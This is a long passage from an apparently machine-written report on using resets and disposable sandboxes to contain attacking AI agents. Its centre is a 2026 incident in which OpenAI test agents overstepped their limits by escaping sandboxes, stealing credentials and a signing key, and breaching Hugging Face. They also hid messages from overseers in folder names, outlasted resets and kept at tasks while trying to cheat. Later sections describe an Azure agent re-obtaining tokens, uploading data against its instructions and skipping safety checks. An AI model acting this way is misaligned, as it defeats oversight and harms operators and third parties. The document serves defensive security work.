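These numbers don't show how much of the increase came from adapting. If every round had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 rounds 14% of the time without learning anything. The benchmark also used only defenders without memory, so it doesn't show how much memory would have helped. A defender that remembers earlier rounds might become suspicious sooner, but an attacker might manipulate it gradually over a long conversation.

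A defender can avoid part of this problem by wiping the workspace but keeping a record of past attempts elsewhere. The attacker who found new passwords in the defender's logs showed that this record needs protection too.

### An experiment that would settle the question

An experimenter could test whether moving defenses work on AI agents by running the same current model against the same network with different defenses. AISI's hardened network would suit this test because the times and costs of attacking it without resets have already been measured.

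The experimenter would vary three things. The network would reset hourly, every six hours, daily or never. Its addresses and credentials would either change every hour or stay the same. In runs with resets, the agent would either keep its notes and tools or lose them at each reset. To make the agent lose them, the experimenter would have to wipe the agent's own machine and start a new session with the original instructions. Otherwise the agent could continue from its earlier conversation.

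This gives 14 combinations. With 20 runs of each, lasting 72 hours per run, total model fees would be about $220,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of roughly $11 an hour. Runs should continue after the first break-in to measure re-entry time. The main results would be the time and cost of the first break-in and of each re-entry, and the share of time the attacker is in control.

Every combination should have the same patches and firewall rules, unlike in the Sandia test. Replaying a recorded attack as a fixed script in each combination would show how much scripted tests exaggerate the benefit.

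Monitoring software should record every alert in a place that resets don't erase, but nobody should act on the alerts during the runs. The experimenter could then calculate how many attacks a defender would have stopped by responding after a minute, an hour or a day. Ordinary users, including legitimate AI agents, should be active on the network so that the experimenter can also measure false alarms and interruptions to their work.

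If agents with notes return within minutes and agents without notes need hours, the value of resets depends mostly on what the attacker can save elsewhere. If both groups return quickly, the model's general skill is enough and resets add little delay. If hourly resets keep out both groups for all 72 hours, the experimenter should extend those runs and add more before concluding that the resets contain the agent.

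## Resets and revoked credentials in the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI wiped and rebuilt a service that its own test agents had taken over, and revoked the credentials they had used. New agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service within two days and gained administrator access to it after about a week. By then they had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the closest thing so far to a real-world test of resets against AI agents, but it is a poor experiment because nobody planned it, OpenAI changed several things at once, and some of the weaknesses the agents used remained after the rebuild.

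### Separate containers with one shared service

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the test of exploit writing described earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant agents in different runs to stay isolated from one another. But many tasks require extra software, so the containers could reach JFrog's package service, Artifactory. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own network, and it could download packages from the internet. By design, many containers logged in to it with the same credential.

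The package service was therefore shared state. Destroying a container erased its files but left everything its agent had written to the service.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get, so it left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, which gradually turned the service into a message board. The shared credential allowed them to write files, so they didn't have to exploit a flaw to do this. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them fetch internet pages through the service.

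On June 26, ExploitGym agents used a different flaw to become administrators of the service. They created two administrator accounts and later installed add-ons that let them run their own commands on it.

OpenAI had two early chances to stop this activity. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

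### The first reset

The agents used the package service so heavily that it became unavailable late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day, found the unauthorized administrator account, and took the service offline. They kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They put a rebuilt version online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. They also removed the shared credential from new containers, blocked the route to administrator access, and restricted the requests agents could make.

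The rebuild also erased the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect. The leaders handling the response did not know the board existed, so they had no reason to stop agents from making another one.

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Three outside researchers later spent six days at the company studying what the agents did after the restart. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), dates the earliest runs in its data to about 21:00 UTC on July 7. Three hours later, an agent reached an outside website through the rebuilt service.

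The table compares how long agents took to gain each kind of access before and after the reset, calculated from the times in the two reports.

| Access | From the first known file on the old service | From the rebuild | From the first studied run after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 36 days | 47 hours | About 3 hours |
| Message board | 22 days | 63 hours | About 19 hours |
| Administrator | 67 days | 7 days | About 5½ days |

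The first column doesn't measure how difficult the original break-in was, because those agents had other tasks and few of them were trying to take over the service. The second column makes the reset look more effective than it was, because the cybersecurity tests were paused for most of the first two days. The third column gives the best estimate of re-entry time, though it isn't exact because some agents were already active before the tests restarted. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6, so the new restrictions had some effect.

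A timeline in OpenAI's blog post lists both the rebuild and the return to the internet under July 8. The technical report's more detailed table dates the rebuild to July 6, two days before the return.

Revoking the old credentials had little effect on communication because agents could create folders on the rebuilt service without logging in, and they wrote messages in the folder names. On July 9, the service issued them new access tokens that lasted a year, again without a login. The agents tried to use these tokens to gain administrator access but failed.

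The agents took five and a half days to regain administrator access, which they did on July 13 by exploiting yet another flaw. Blocking the old route may have delayed them much longer than wiping the service did. But they spent much of that time on Hugging Face, so they probably needed less than five and a half days.

### A message board as memory

Wijk and colleagues found that an agent discovered the folder trick while looking for a way to cheat on its task. It tested the trick for about seven hours, concluded that the task was impossible, and realized that folder names could carry a request for help to other agents. It posted its first message at about 23:00 UTC on July 8. Other agents had begun communicating by a different method about five hours earlier, but this board became far more popular. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

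OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them had used the board by July 13. If there were 20,000 agents, 6% took part. A defense that isolated the other 94% would not have been sufficient, because one agent's discovery was enough to connect the other participants.

The board let agents pass work from one run to another. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave the new agent a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent could then skip some work instead of re-deriving what the founder had learned, and it assigned parts of the remaining work to hundreds of other agents.

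Agents also used the board to get through resets of their own containers. These resets happened in waves between July 9 and 12, and apparently no one intended them as a defense. Each one returned the container and the agent's memory of the session to an earlier state, but left the agent's messages on the board. One agent found messages that it had written before a reset and no longer remembered sending. Some agents began saving backup notes to the board.

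Wijk and colleagues estimate that these resets erased only 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Most runs lost some work, but usually only a little. The resets might have mattered more if the agents had not been able to save notes elsewhere, but there was no comparison group without a board.

The agents tried to learn when resets would come, as a sensible attacker does in the FlipIt model. One used past resets to predict the time of the next wave, but was wrong. Others built programs that regularly posted to the board, so that a sudden silence would reveal when a container had reset. Some wanted to cause resets because they had built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and hoped a reset would load those instead of the originals. One agent volunteered to test a way of triggering a reset and never came back. The others warned everyone on the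 board not to repeat the test.

OpenAI also found that agents had replaced a trusted container image in the package service's cache with one they controlled. Any container created or restarted from that image would have run the agents' code from the start. OpenAI found no evidence that any container did so.

### What Hugging Face recovered and replaced

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next day, agents used a flaw in Hugging Face's dataset processing to read secrets from one of its servers. By the afternoon they could run their own commands there. According to OpenAI, they went on to run code on 41 servers and, within 13 hours of the first command, gained administrator-level or similar access to several groups of machines.

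Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the attackers took from July 9 to 13. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, gives the daily totals.

| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 |
| July 10 | 1,135 |
| July 11 | 7,677 |
| July 12 | 3,892 |
| July 13 | 1,130 |

In this attack, the ephemeral environments belonged mainly to the attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that used a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and was controlled through public services. The short life of each sandbox did little to stop the attack because the agents kept their instructions and results elsewhere.

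*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of how the attack worked. The agents took over a sandbox belonging to another cloud company's customer and used it as an outside base. Commands run inside Hugging Face sent their output to datasets on its website, where the agents could collect it. If Hugging Face had rebuilt a single server, the agents would have lost the program running there but could still have read the results it had already sent.

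The outside base also helped the defenders, because Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it during the response and used them to reconstruct the attack. Storing notes outside the reset area protects them from resets, but may leave evidence in a place the attacker doesn't control.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. The order of these steps isn't clear from its statement. As at Trivy, replacing credentials alone would not have been enough.

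The stolen credentials remained usable for much longer than the agents needed. Agents posted the first server credentials to the message board 26 minutes after obtaining them. The last recovered action came more than two days later, on July 13, when Hugging Face cut off access and asked the cloud company to shut the agents out of their outside base.

Some of the remaining agents noticed that their tokens no longer worked. One assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the board that a token had stopped working and that its line of attack was no longer viable. Wijk and colleagues' analysis supports the conclusion that Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13.

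But the attack had slowed before then. A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, including JAN183411, the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. All 11 agents that an AI analysis rated as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators don't know why, but think that something outside the agents ended their runs. The number of recovered actions fell by half from July 11 to July 12, before Hugging Face cut off access, so its cleanup did not cause the drop.

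It is also unclear how hard the remaining agents would have tried to return. Most of the coordinators were gone, and the smaller group that was left faced patched flaws, new credentials and the loss of its outside base all at once. Hugging Face's response was more complete than OpenAI's first reset, and the published accounts describe no return. But those accounts don't show that the response would have held against all of the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack.

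### Administrator access without a foothold

Agents obtained the package service's signing key in the July 13 break-in at OpenAI. Anyone who held the key could make new administrator tokens, even after the original agent had stopped and its container no longer existed.

On July 19, agents in another test run, using a different internal model, found the key material and the code for making tokens in a part of the package service that anyone could read without logging in. Agents in earlier runs had left these files there. The new agents unlocked the key, made a token and became administrators. OpenAI notes that they "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target".

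OpenAI had not reset the package service since July 6, so this was not a return after a reset. The earlier runs had ended, but destroying their containers made no difference because the files were still on the service, which still accepted the key six days after the theft. Wiping the readable storage would have removed this copy of the key, but OpenAI found that agents had also copied a signing key to an outside site. Only replacing the key would have made every copy useless.

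OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets belonging to OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also created an administrator account at 16:48, which responders deleted about eight hours later.

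### The shutdown from July 20

OpenAI's second response was much broader than its first. Early on July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They rebuilt the machines they knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

At first they also denied containers in this research environment all outbound network access. They blocked the containers' access to the package service and later removed the service from the environment, so a new agent could no longer leave notes there or use it to reach the internet.

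Then OpenAI shut down the agents themselves. By July 23, it had stopped the known workloads of the research model family behind most of the attack and had locked down the model's weights. It stopped all training and use of the model on July 25. On July 29, it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use.

A reset does not change the model's general skill, but OpenAI could also take away the agents' access to the model. Hugging Face could not do that. It could fix its servers and revoke its credentials, but at first it did not know which model was attacking it.

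Neither OpenAI nor the independent investigators describe any agent returning after these steps. However, OpenAI had shut down the agents most likely to test the new network restrictions, so this does not show how well the restrictions would contain a determined agent.

### What remained after each step

The agents used several kinds of leftovers. The next table lists the steps that failed to remove them and the steps that later did.

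| What remained | What failed to remove it | What removed it or made it useless |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and files on the package service | Ending individual runs; resetting containers | The July 6 wipe, but agents began again; later removal of the service |
| A valid signing key | Ending the runs that stole it | A new key, or removal of the service that trusted the old one |
| Unfixed flaws in the service | The July 6 rebuild | Software fixes, or removal of the service |
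| Accounts and computers owned by others | Any reset at OpenAI | Action by their owners or hosts |
| Habits learned in training, possibly | Any reset of the service | Shutdown of the model |

The flaws explain much of what happened after July 6. OpenAI blocked one known route to administrator access and reported that flaw to JFrog the same day, but the rebuilt software had others. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that a later release of the package service lists eight flaws credited to OpenAI, though not all of them necessarily played a part in the incident. Still, an agent that can find new flaws in a rebuilt service does not depend on notes from the old one.

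Some of what the agents left behind was outside both companies. From July 9 to 13, they used someone else's account on a storage platform to hold data, credentials and attack programs. They had found the account's password on the public internet. Neither company could erase those files with a reset.

Stolen credentials can also keep working after an attack ends, so victims need to warn each other. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had already done so, which is how OpenAI realized the two companies were investigating the same attack. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already revoked two of the credentials.

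The last row of the table is the least certain. The research model was in training in May and June, when the first message board existed. OpenAI found that agents increasingly shared data through unapproved channels during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. OpenAI believes that training rewarded this behavior and probably made using the package service as a message board a more obvious idea.

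If so, some of the first board's effect survived the July 6 wipe in the model's weights. The model would only need to have learned that shared services are good places to look for other agents, even if it hadn't memorized any messages.

But the agent that founded the new board could also have worked this out on the spot. Its recorded reasoning shows it testing what the service allowed, noticing other agents' activity, and then asking them for help. A capable model with no such training might have done the same. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could give the same tasks to a version of the model saved before May and to a later one, and count how often each starts a new board. A difference could still come from other training in between, so the best comparison would be two models trained identically except for access to the board. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model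 because OpenAI had already deactivated it.

### What the timing can show

Nobody knows whether the reset gained OpenAI two days, because there was no second group of agents working on an identical service that OpenAI had left alone. The old service had already failed under the load, so OpenAI would have had to restore it somehow even without the reset.

The first response also combined a wipe, revoked credentials, a blocked flaw, new limits on requests and a pause in testing, any of which could explain part of the delay. The agents regained internet access quickly but administrator access slowly, which suggests that blocking the flaw helped more than the wipe. However, this is only one comparison, and the agents' interests changed partway through.

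The attacking agents also changed after the reset. Before it, agents had used the service during ordinary training as well as security tests. Afterward, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a difficult security test, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Even if the reset made each agent's task harder, a larger and more persistent group could still have succeeded sooner.

The runs that began on July 7 used new agents, and OpenAI gave them the same kind of task again, so no agent had to retain its goal through the reset. This makes the incident a good example of an organization that keeps starting new agents on a problem, but weaker evidence that an individual agent will keep pursuing its goal after losing its memory.

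Most of the independent evidence dates from after the first reset. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues put its formal start at June 26, but they saw only one transcript from before the reset. OpenAI also excluded its own response from the review. The claim that the reset erased every old message therefore depends on OpenAI's own account. If some messages had survived, the agents' quick return would be less surprising and would be weaker evidence that they could start again from nothing.

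The evidence is strongest on shared state. Investigators could trace messages from the agents that wrote them to those that read them, and could see agents using another run's findings. This is good evidence that disposable containers don't isolate agents that can all write to the same service. The incident provides much less evidence about how well a reset works when it also clears shared storage, replaces signing keys and closes the known flaws while the attackers keep trying. Neither company faced those conditions long enough to learn the result.

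### An ordinary security failure or a new kind of attacker

Much of the incident would be familiar to break-in investigators. Many containers shared one password, a service with internet access sat next to systems that were supposed to have none, and responders left a stolen signing key in use, apparently unaware of the theft. An alert in June had pointed to the problem. A patient human intruder could have exploited the same mistakes, and fixing them would have stopped many of the steps described here for any attacker.

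Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris Worm, a self-spreading program that a student released in 1988. He calls both experiments that escaped the lab, and asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under the US computer crime law. On this view, the technology's novelty shouldn't distract from the responsibility of the people who ran it.

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that basic measures such as limited permissions and separated networks remain vital. But it also calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorization. Hugging Face, which handles attacks regularly, described the incident as unlike anything it had dealt with before.

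The agents' behavior supports the claim that something about the incident was new. OpenAI reports that they rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed the test would reject answers obtained this way. They kept going for days and attacked another company without improving their scores. A human intruder who already had the answers would have had many more reasons to stop.

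Some agents that were running out of time, or thought they had already failed, also agreed to risky experiments so that others could learn from the results. Most resets make an attacker lose its own work, which is less of a deterrent when the attacker treats its run as expendable and expects another copy to continue.

This persistence arose partly because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, given some agents very large budgets, and assigned tasks that may have been impossible. In tests after the incident, the tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software that come with its public products. So capable agents do not always behave this way, but an attacker would have no reason to add those restraints.

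Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. One of the three independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it may be the last one. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

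The two views are closer on the first reset than they may seem. Ordinary security mistakes left the agents a way back, and their number and persistence made it likely that one would find it quickly. OpenAI's new agents were using folder names to pass messages within a day of starting work, while a human team might have taken weeks to notice that this was possible, or might never have looked.

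## How operators build disposable environments for agents

Operators make an agent's environment disposable by storing the agent's instructions, credentials and results outside the machine that runs its code. They can then destroy the machine without losing anything valuable. But wiping the machine doesn't erase what is stored elsewhere, so a misbehaving agent may recover its notes and plans in the next environment.

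Most public accounts of these systems come from the companies that run or sell them. They describe how a design should work and sometimes how fast it is, but rarely how often it stops an attack.

### Starting from a clean image

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its online shop is slow and propose a fix. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container.

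Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which the harness, the sandbox and the session record shared one container. When the container failed, the user lost the session. In the current design, the harness and the record are outside the sandbox, and the harness starts a sandbox only when the agent needs one. If the sandbox fails, the agent can request another. If the harness fails, a new one reads the record and continues from the last event.

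A new sandbox starts from an image that contains the operating system and common software. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, add packages to this image in advance. A malicious package in the image would reappear in every new sandbox.

Some operators instead start sandboxes from a snapshot, which also contains the memory and running programs of an earlier sandbox. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore agents' work. One of them, E2B, keeps snapshots until someone deletes them and can start many sandboxes from the same one. If an operator takes a snapshot after a break-in, every sandbox started from it could contain the intruder's foothold.

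### Containers and small virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes, but the program still uses the host machine's kernel. A flaw in that kernel can let the program escape. On July 19, OpenAI's agents adapted a published exploit for a Linux flaw, broke out of one of the package service's containers and took full control of the host machine.

A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to get through the virtualization software to reach the host. A third option, Google's gVisor, runs a program between the container and the host's kernel that handles most of the requests the container would otherwise send to that kernel. AWS Labs ranks plain containers as the weakest of the three and microVMs as the strongest. The examples in the table come from an InfoQ comparison (2026).

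| Method | What separates the agent's code from the host | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Restrictions that the shared kernel enforces | Cloudflare Sandboxes |
| gVisor | A program that handles most kernel requests | Google's GKE Agent Sandbox |
| MicroVM | A separate kernel and a boundary enforced by the processor | AWS Lambda MicroVMs, Azure Container Apps |

A strong sandbox doesn't help if the agent can leave through a service it is allowed to use. On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents each took control of the virtual machine around their test sandbox. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet. When OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, the agent got out by exploiting the package service instead.

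### Credentials outside the agent's reach

To investigate the slow shop, the agent has to log in to the company's code repository and cloud account. If its credentials are in the sandbox, any program running there may be able to copy them.

Short-lived credentials did not solve this for Microsoft. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes an early test in which the Azure agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens in its files for later use.

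Microsoft has since moved the harness out of the sandbox and put a credential broker between the agent and the services it uses. When the agent uploads code, its Git program receives a handle, a string that is useless by itself. The request leaves through a proxy, a separate program that checks all outgoing traffic. The proxy confirms that the handle belongs to this tool call, this repository and this operation, then replaces it with a real, short-lived credential. The handle works only once, so an intruder can't use a copy made afterward, and the operator has no stolen key to rotate when the sandbox is destroyed.

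Microsoft's product documentation is less clear about where the real credential goes. In one passage, an identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, which runs in the sandbox. In another, the proxy adds the token and the tool never handles it. Only the second arrangement would fully protect the token from other code in the sandbox.

Anthropic also keeps most credentials in a vault and has a proxy use them for the agent. For Git, it uses the repository's access token to set up the connection when the sandbox starts, so the agent doesn't handle the token. That protection depends on keeping the token out of any settings file the agent can read.

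A broker can't determine whether an authorized action is sensible, so Microsoft requires a person to approve every change the Azure agent makes to a production system. Microsoft also blocks deletions and is building a separate checker that would let low-risk changes through without human approval.

### Limited outbound access and exported results

The Azure agent once needed to read a screenshot and had no tool for it, so it found a free text-recognition website and uploaded the image there. The image was a test, but a customer's data could have left the same way. The network allowed the upload even though the agent's instructions prohibited it. Mehta and Agarwal report that the sandbox now blocks outbound connections by default, at a boundary that the agent can't change.

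How much of this protection a customer gets may depend on the outbound access setting. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed "Unrestricted" as the default. Microsoft's *Network Controls*, from August, recommends that mode only for development, testing and nonsensitive work. A "Limited" mode allows connections only to listed addresses, and a third mode sends most traffic through the customer's own network, where the customer can inspect it.

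A list of approved addresses still leaves gaps. The agent has to reach GitHub to do its job, so an intruder could send stolen data there too. The broker narrows this gap by tying each handle to one repository.

When the agent has found the cause of the slowdown, it exports a report and a proposed code change, which have to outlast the sandbox. They can carry a hidden message or a malicious script to the next agent that reads them, so the operator should check them before that happens.

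### What outlives the sandbox

Microsoft's documentation describes starting a fresh process for each tool call and ending all of that call's processes when the call finishes. Ending a process doesn't erase the files it has written. To erase them, the operator has to destroy the sandbox's disk, and copies may still remain elsewhere.

| Step | What could survive | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
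| Clean image | Altered images, snapshots, cached packages | Rebuilding from trusted sources; deleting later snapshots |
| Isolation | A foothold on the host after an escape | Rebuilding the host |
| Credentials | Copied keys; accounts and keys the agent created | Revoking all of them |
| Outbound access | Messages on package mirrors; files on outside websites | Clearing the mirror or making it read-only; asking the website's owner |
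| Export | Instructions or code in output repositories | Checking the output before another agent reads it |
| Destruction | Conversation records, logs and agent memory files | Starting the next agent without them |

Agent memory is the hardest of these to give up because operators want agents to learn from earlier work. The Azure agent's memory files persist across sessions, as do the lessons it draws from each one. Its conversations remain until someone deletes them.

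This memory has already caused trouble without an attacker. In one case, the agent found a customer's password or key in a code repository. It included the secret in its report and saved it to memory with a reminder not to use it. Destroying the sandbox would have left both copies in place. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model reads them.

In another case, the agent had to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third. The agent remembered a similar situation in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

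If several people share an agent, one of them can add something to its memory that later affects a more privileged user's session. Microsoft addresses this by using the user's role to determine which memories the agent can read or change.

Anthropic's session log has the same double effect. The log is append-only, so new entries never overwrite old ones, which is useful to investigators. But Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that an operator can reconstruct a whole run from the log at any point. To stop a misbehaving agent, an operator therefore has to end the session, because an agent that loses its container can get another.

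### OpenAI's plan after the incident

OpenAI's plan for its research systems assumes that agents may take over any single workload, service or machine, possibly through an unknown flaw. It requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. As an emergency measure on July 20, OpenAI had already required microVMs throughout the research environment where the incident began.

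The plan also puts separate network barriers at these sandboxes and at the surrounding cluster of machines. Neither a sandbox nor a service it has taken over should be able to change the barriers or open a new way out. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, which would close off the kind of route the agents took in July.

High-risk workloads can get internet material only from a service that supplies cached copies, and only when a specific task requires it. This service also needs close control, because on May 26 agents used an earlier one, WebCache, to create a repository on Hugging Face's website and set up a small program there that relayed their requests to other sites.

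In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Ashley Kingscote (2026) also argues that one sandbox isn't enough for testing agents' hacking abilities. Kingscote recommends several layers of isolation with monitoring throughout, and expects the hardest part to be processing millions of early warning signs fast enough to act on them.

OpenAI is adding decoys that raise an alarm, as well as monitors that read agents' recorded reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff who can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes should pause the work. OpenAI is also developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

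A pause could therefore take about an hour, compared with the five and a half hours between the alert on July 19 and the first steps to stop the tests. An hour is still a long time, because the agents shared Hugging Face's server credentials within 26 minutes of obtaining them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but its researchers made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

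OpenAI has not published any tests of the finished design. It plans to have its own models attack the new environment regularly. Results from those attacks would be much better evidence than the plan.

### Start-up time and the price of isolation

A new sandbox can now start in a fraction of a second. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) describes a pool of sandboxes that Google's system prepares in advance. One cluster can supply 300 sandboxes a second. At that rate, it could replace the sandboxes of all of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board in about four seconds.

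*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how long several systems take to return an agent to an earlier state. The table combines its results with figures from Google and AWS Labs.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Return to a recent saved state in DeltaBox | 0.002 seconds |
| Get a prepared sandbox from Google's pool | Up to 0.2 seconds in 90% of cases |
| Restore an E2B virtual machine | 0.4 seconds |
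| Copy the files back, restart the agent and repeat its earlier actions | 14.2 seconds |
| Start the first gVisor sandbox on a machine | 60 to 90 seconds |

In the 14.2-second case, copying the files took only 4% of the time. Restarting the agent and reloading its data took 45%, and repeating its earlier actions took 51%.

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed since the last saved state and keeps a copy of the running program ready. This is useful for undoing an agent's mistake, but a recent saved state may already include an intruder's foothold. To remove the intruder, the operator has to restore a state from before the break-in and lose the work done since.

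Starting a sandbox only when an agent needs it can save more time than making it start faster. When Anthropic made this change, the median wait for an agent's first response fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

Stronger isolation also takes up computing capacity. Google Cloud tested how many agents it could run on one server. IT Brief Australia reports that 61 agents fit when each had its own microVM, compared with 133 in a set-up designed for speed and 274 in one designed for low cost. Google also changed how it scheduled the agents, so the difference can't be attributed to microVMs alone.

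### Lost work, broken sessions and destroyed evidence

If the agent investigating the shop needs five hours and its sandbox resets every hour, it will never finish unless it can save its progress. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that removes sandboxes between an agent's actions and rebuilds them later. The system removes a sandbox only if the conversation and plan are stored outside the sandbox, all files that must be kept are in designated folders, and every process has ended. If the agent has started a test server that it will need again, the system leaves the sandbox running.

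An agent that meets these conditions loses almost nothing in a reset, even if it is doing something its operator doesn't want.

Restoring only part of an agent's state can cause new errors. Wu and colleagues point out that the outside world doesn't return to its earlier state when the agent does. An agent restored to a point before it made a payment may pay again, and they produced such a double payment in a real agent system. To prevent this, the operator needs a record of completed actions that resets don't change, and the agent has to check it before acting.

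A wipe can also destroy the evidence of how an intruder got in. OpenAI copied the package service's storage before rebuilding it in July, and preserved files later helped link its investigation to Hugging Face's.

To keep the evidence, the operator can cut the sandbox off from the network, then copy its disk and memory before destroying it. Dong and colleagues cite E2B's figure of about four seconds per gigabyte of memory to save a virtual machine, so one with eight gigabytes would take about half a minute. The copy may contain malware and secrets, so the operator should restrict access to it and never use it to start a new sandbox.

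### After each task, on a schedule or on an alert

Giving the agent a new sandbox for every task loses no work, because the agent has already delivered its results from the previous task. It also keeps one task's leftover files from reaching the next. But the time between resets is then as long as the task, and some of OpenAI's agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

A scheduled reset limits how long an agent can work before losing its progress, even if nobody has noticed a problem. Amazon's microVMs run for up to eight hours, according to Noqta's *AWS Lambda MicroVMs* (2026). On AISI's hardened network, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to succeed, so an agent that lost all its progress after eight hours would usually have failed. However, the fastest run took only 5.3 hours. Operators should also check what a time limit erases. AWS (2026) advertises that these microVMs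 preserve their state, and Google's system can suspend an idle agent and resume it later. A foothold in a suspended sandbox is still there when the sandbox resumes.

Resetting on an alert interrupts work only when something looks wrong, but it doesn't remove an intruder the monitors miss. An agent can also trigger resets on purpose, as some of OpenAI's agents hoped to do. An operator can combine all three methods by using a new sandbox for each task, setting a maximum age for long tasks, and stopping the agent immediately after a serious alert.

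An operator can set a sandbox's maximum age by measuring re-entry time on a copy of the system. A tester gives a foothold to an agent running a current model, resets the sandbox, and records how long the agent takes to get back in. The agent should keep any notes it stored outside the sandbox. After many trials, the operator should base the maximum age on one of the fastest re-entry times, because an average would hide them.

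The holding-time formula gives the longest acceptable window between resets as the re-entry time divided by the share of time the intruder should be kept out. OpenAI's agents reached the internet about three hours after testing restarted. An operator would have to reset about every three hours and 20 minutes to keep such agents offline 90% of the time. If each reset required 14.2 seconds of recovery, the agents would lose about 0.1% of their working time.

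If re-entry took one minute, the operator would have to reset every 67 seconds, and the same recovery would take up 21% of the time. A prepared sandbox that starts in 0.2 seconds would reduce this to 0.3%. Any step longer than 67 seconds would still never finish, so fixing the flaw or removing the notes the agent keeps outside the sandbox would be more practical than resetting faster.

The three-hour figure is also probably too high. OpenAI had just erased the agents' message board and blocked some of their old routes, so the agents had to find a new way out. An agent that had saved the new method could use it again much sooner, so the tester should time second and third returns as well. The operator should repeat the measurement whenever a more capable model becomes available.
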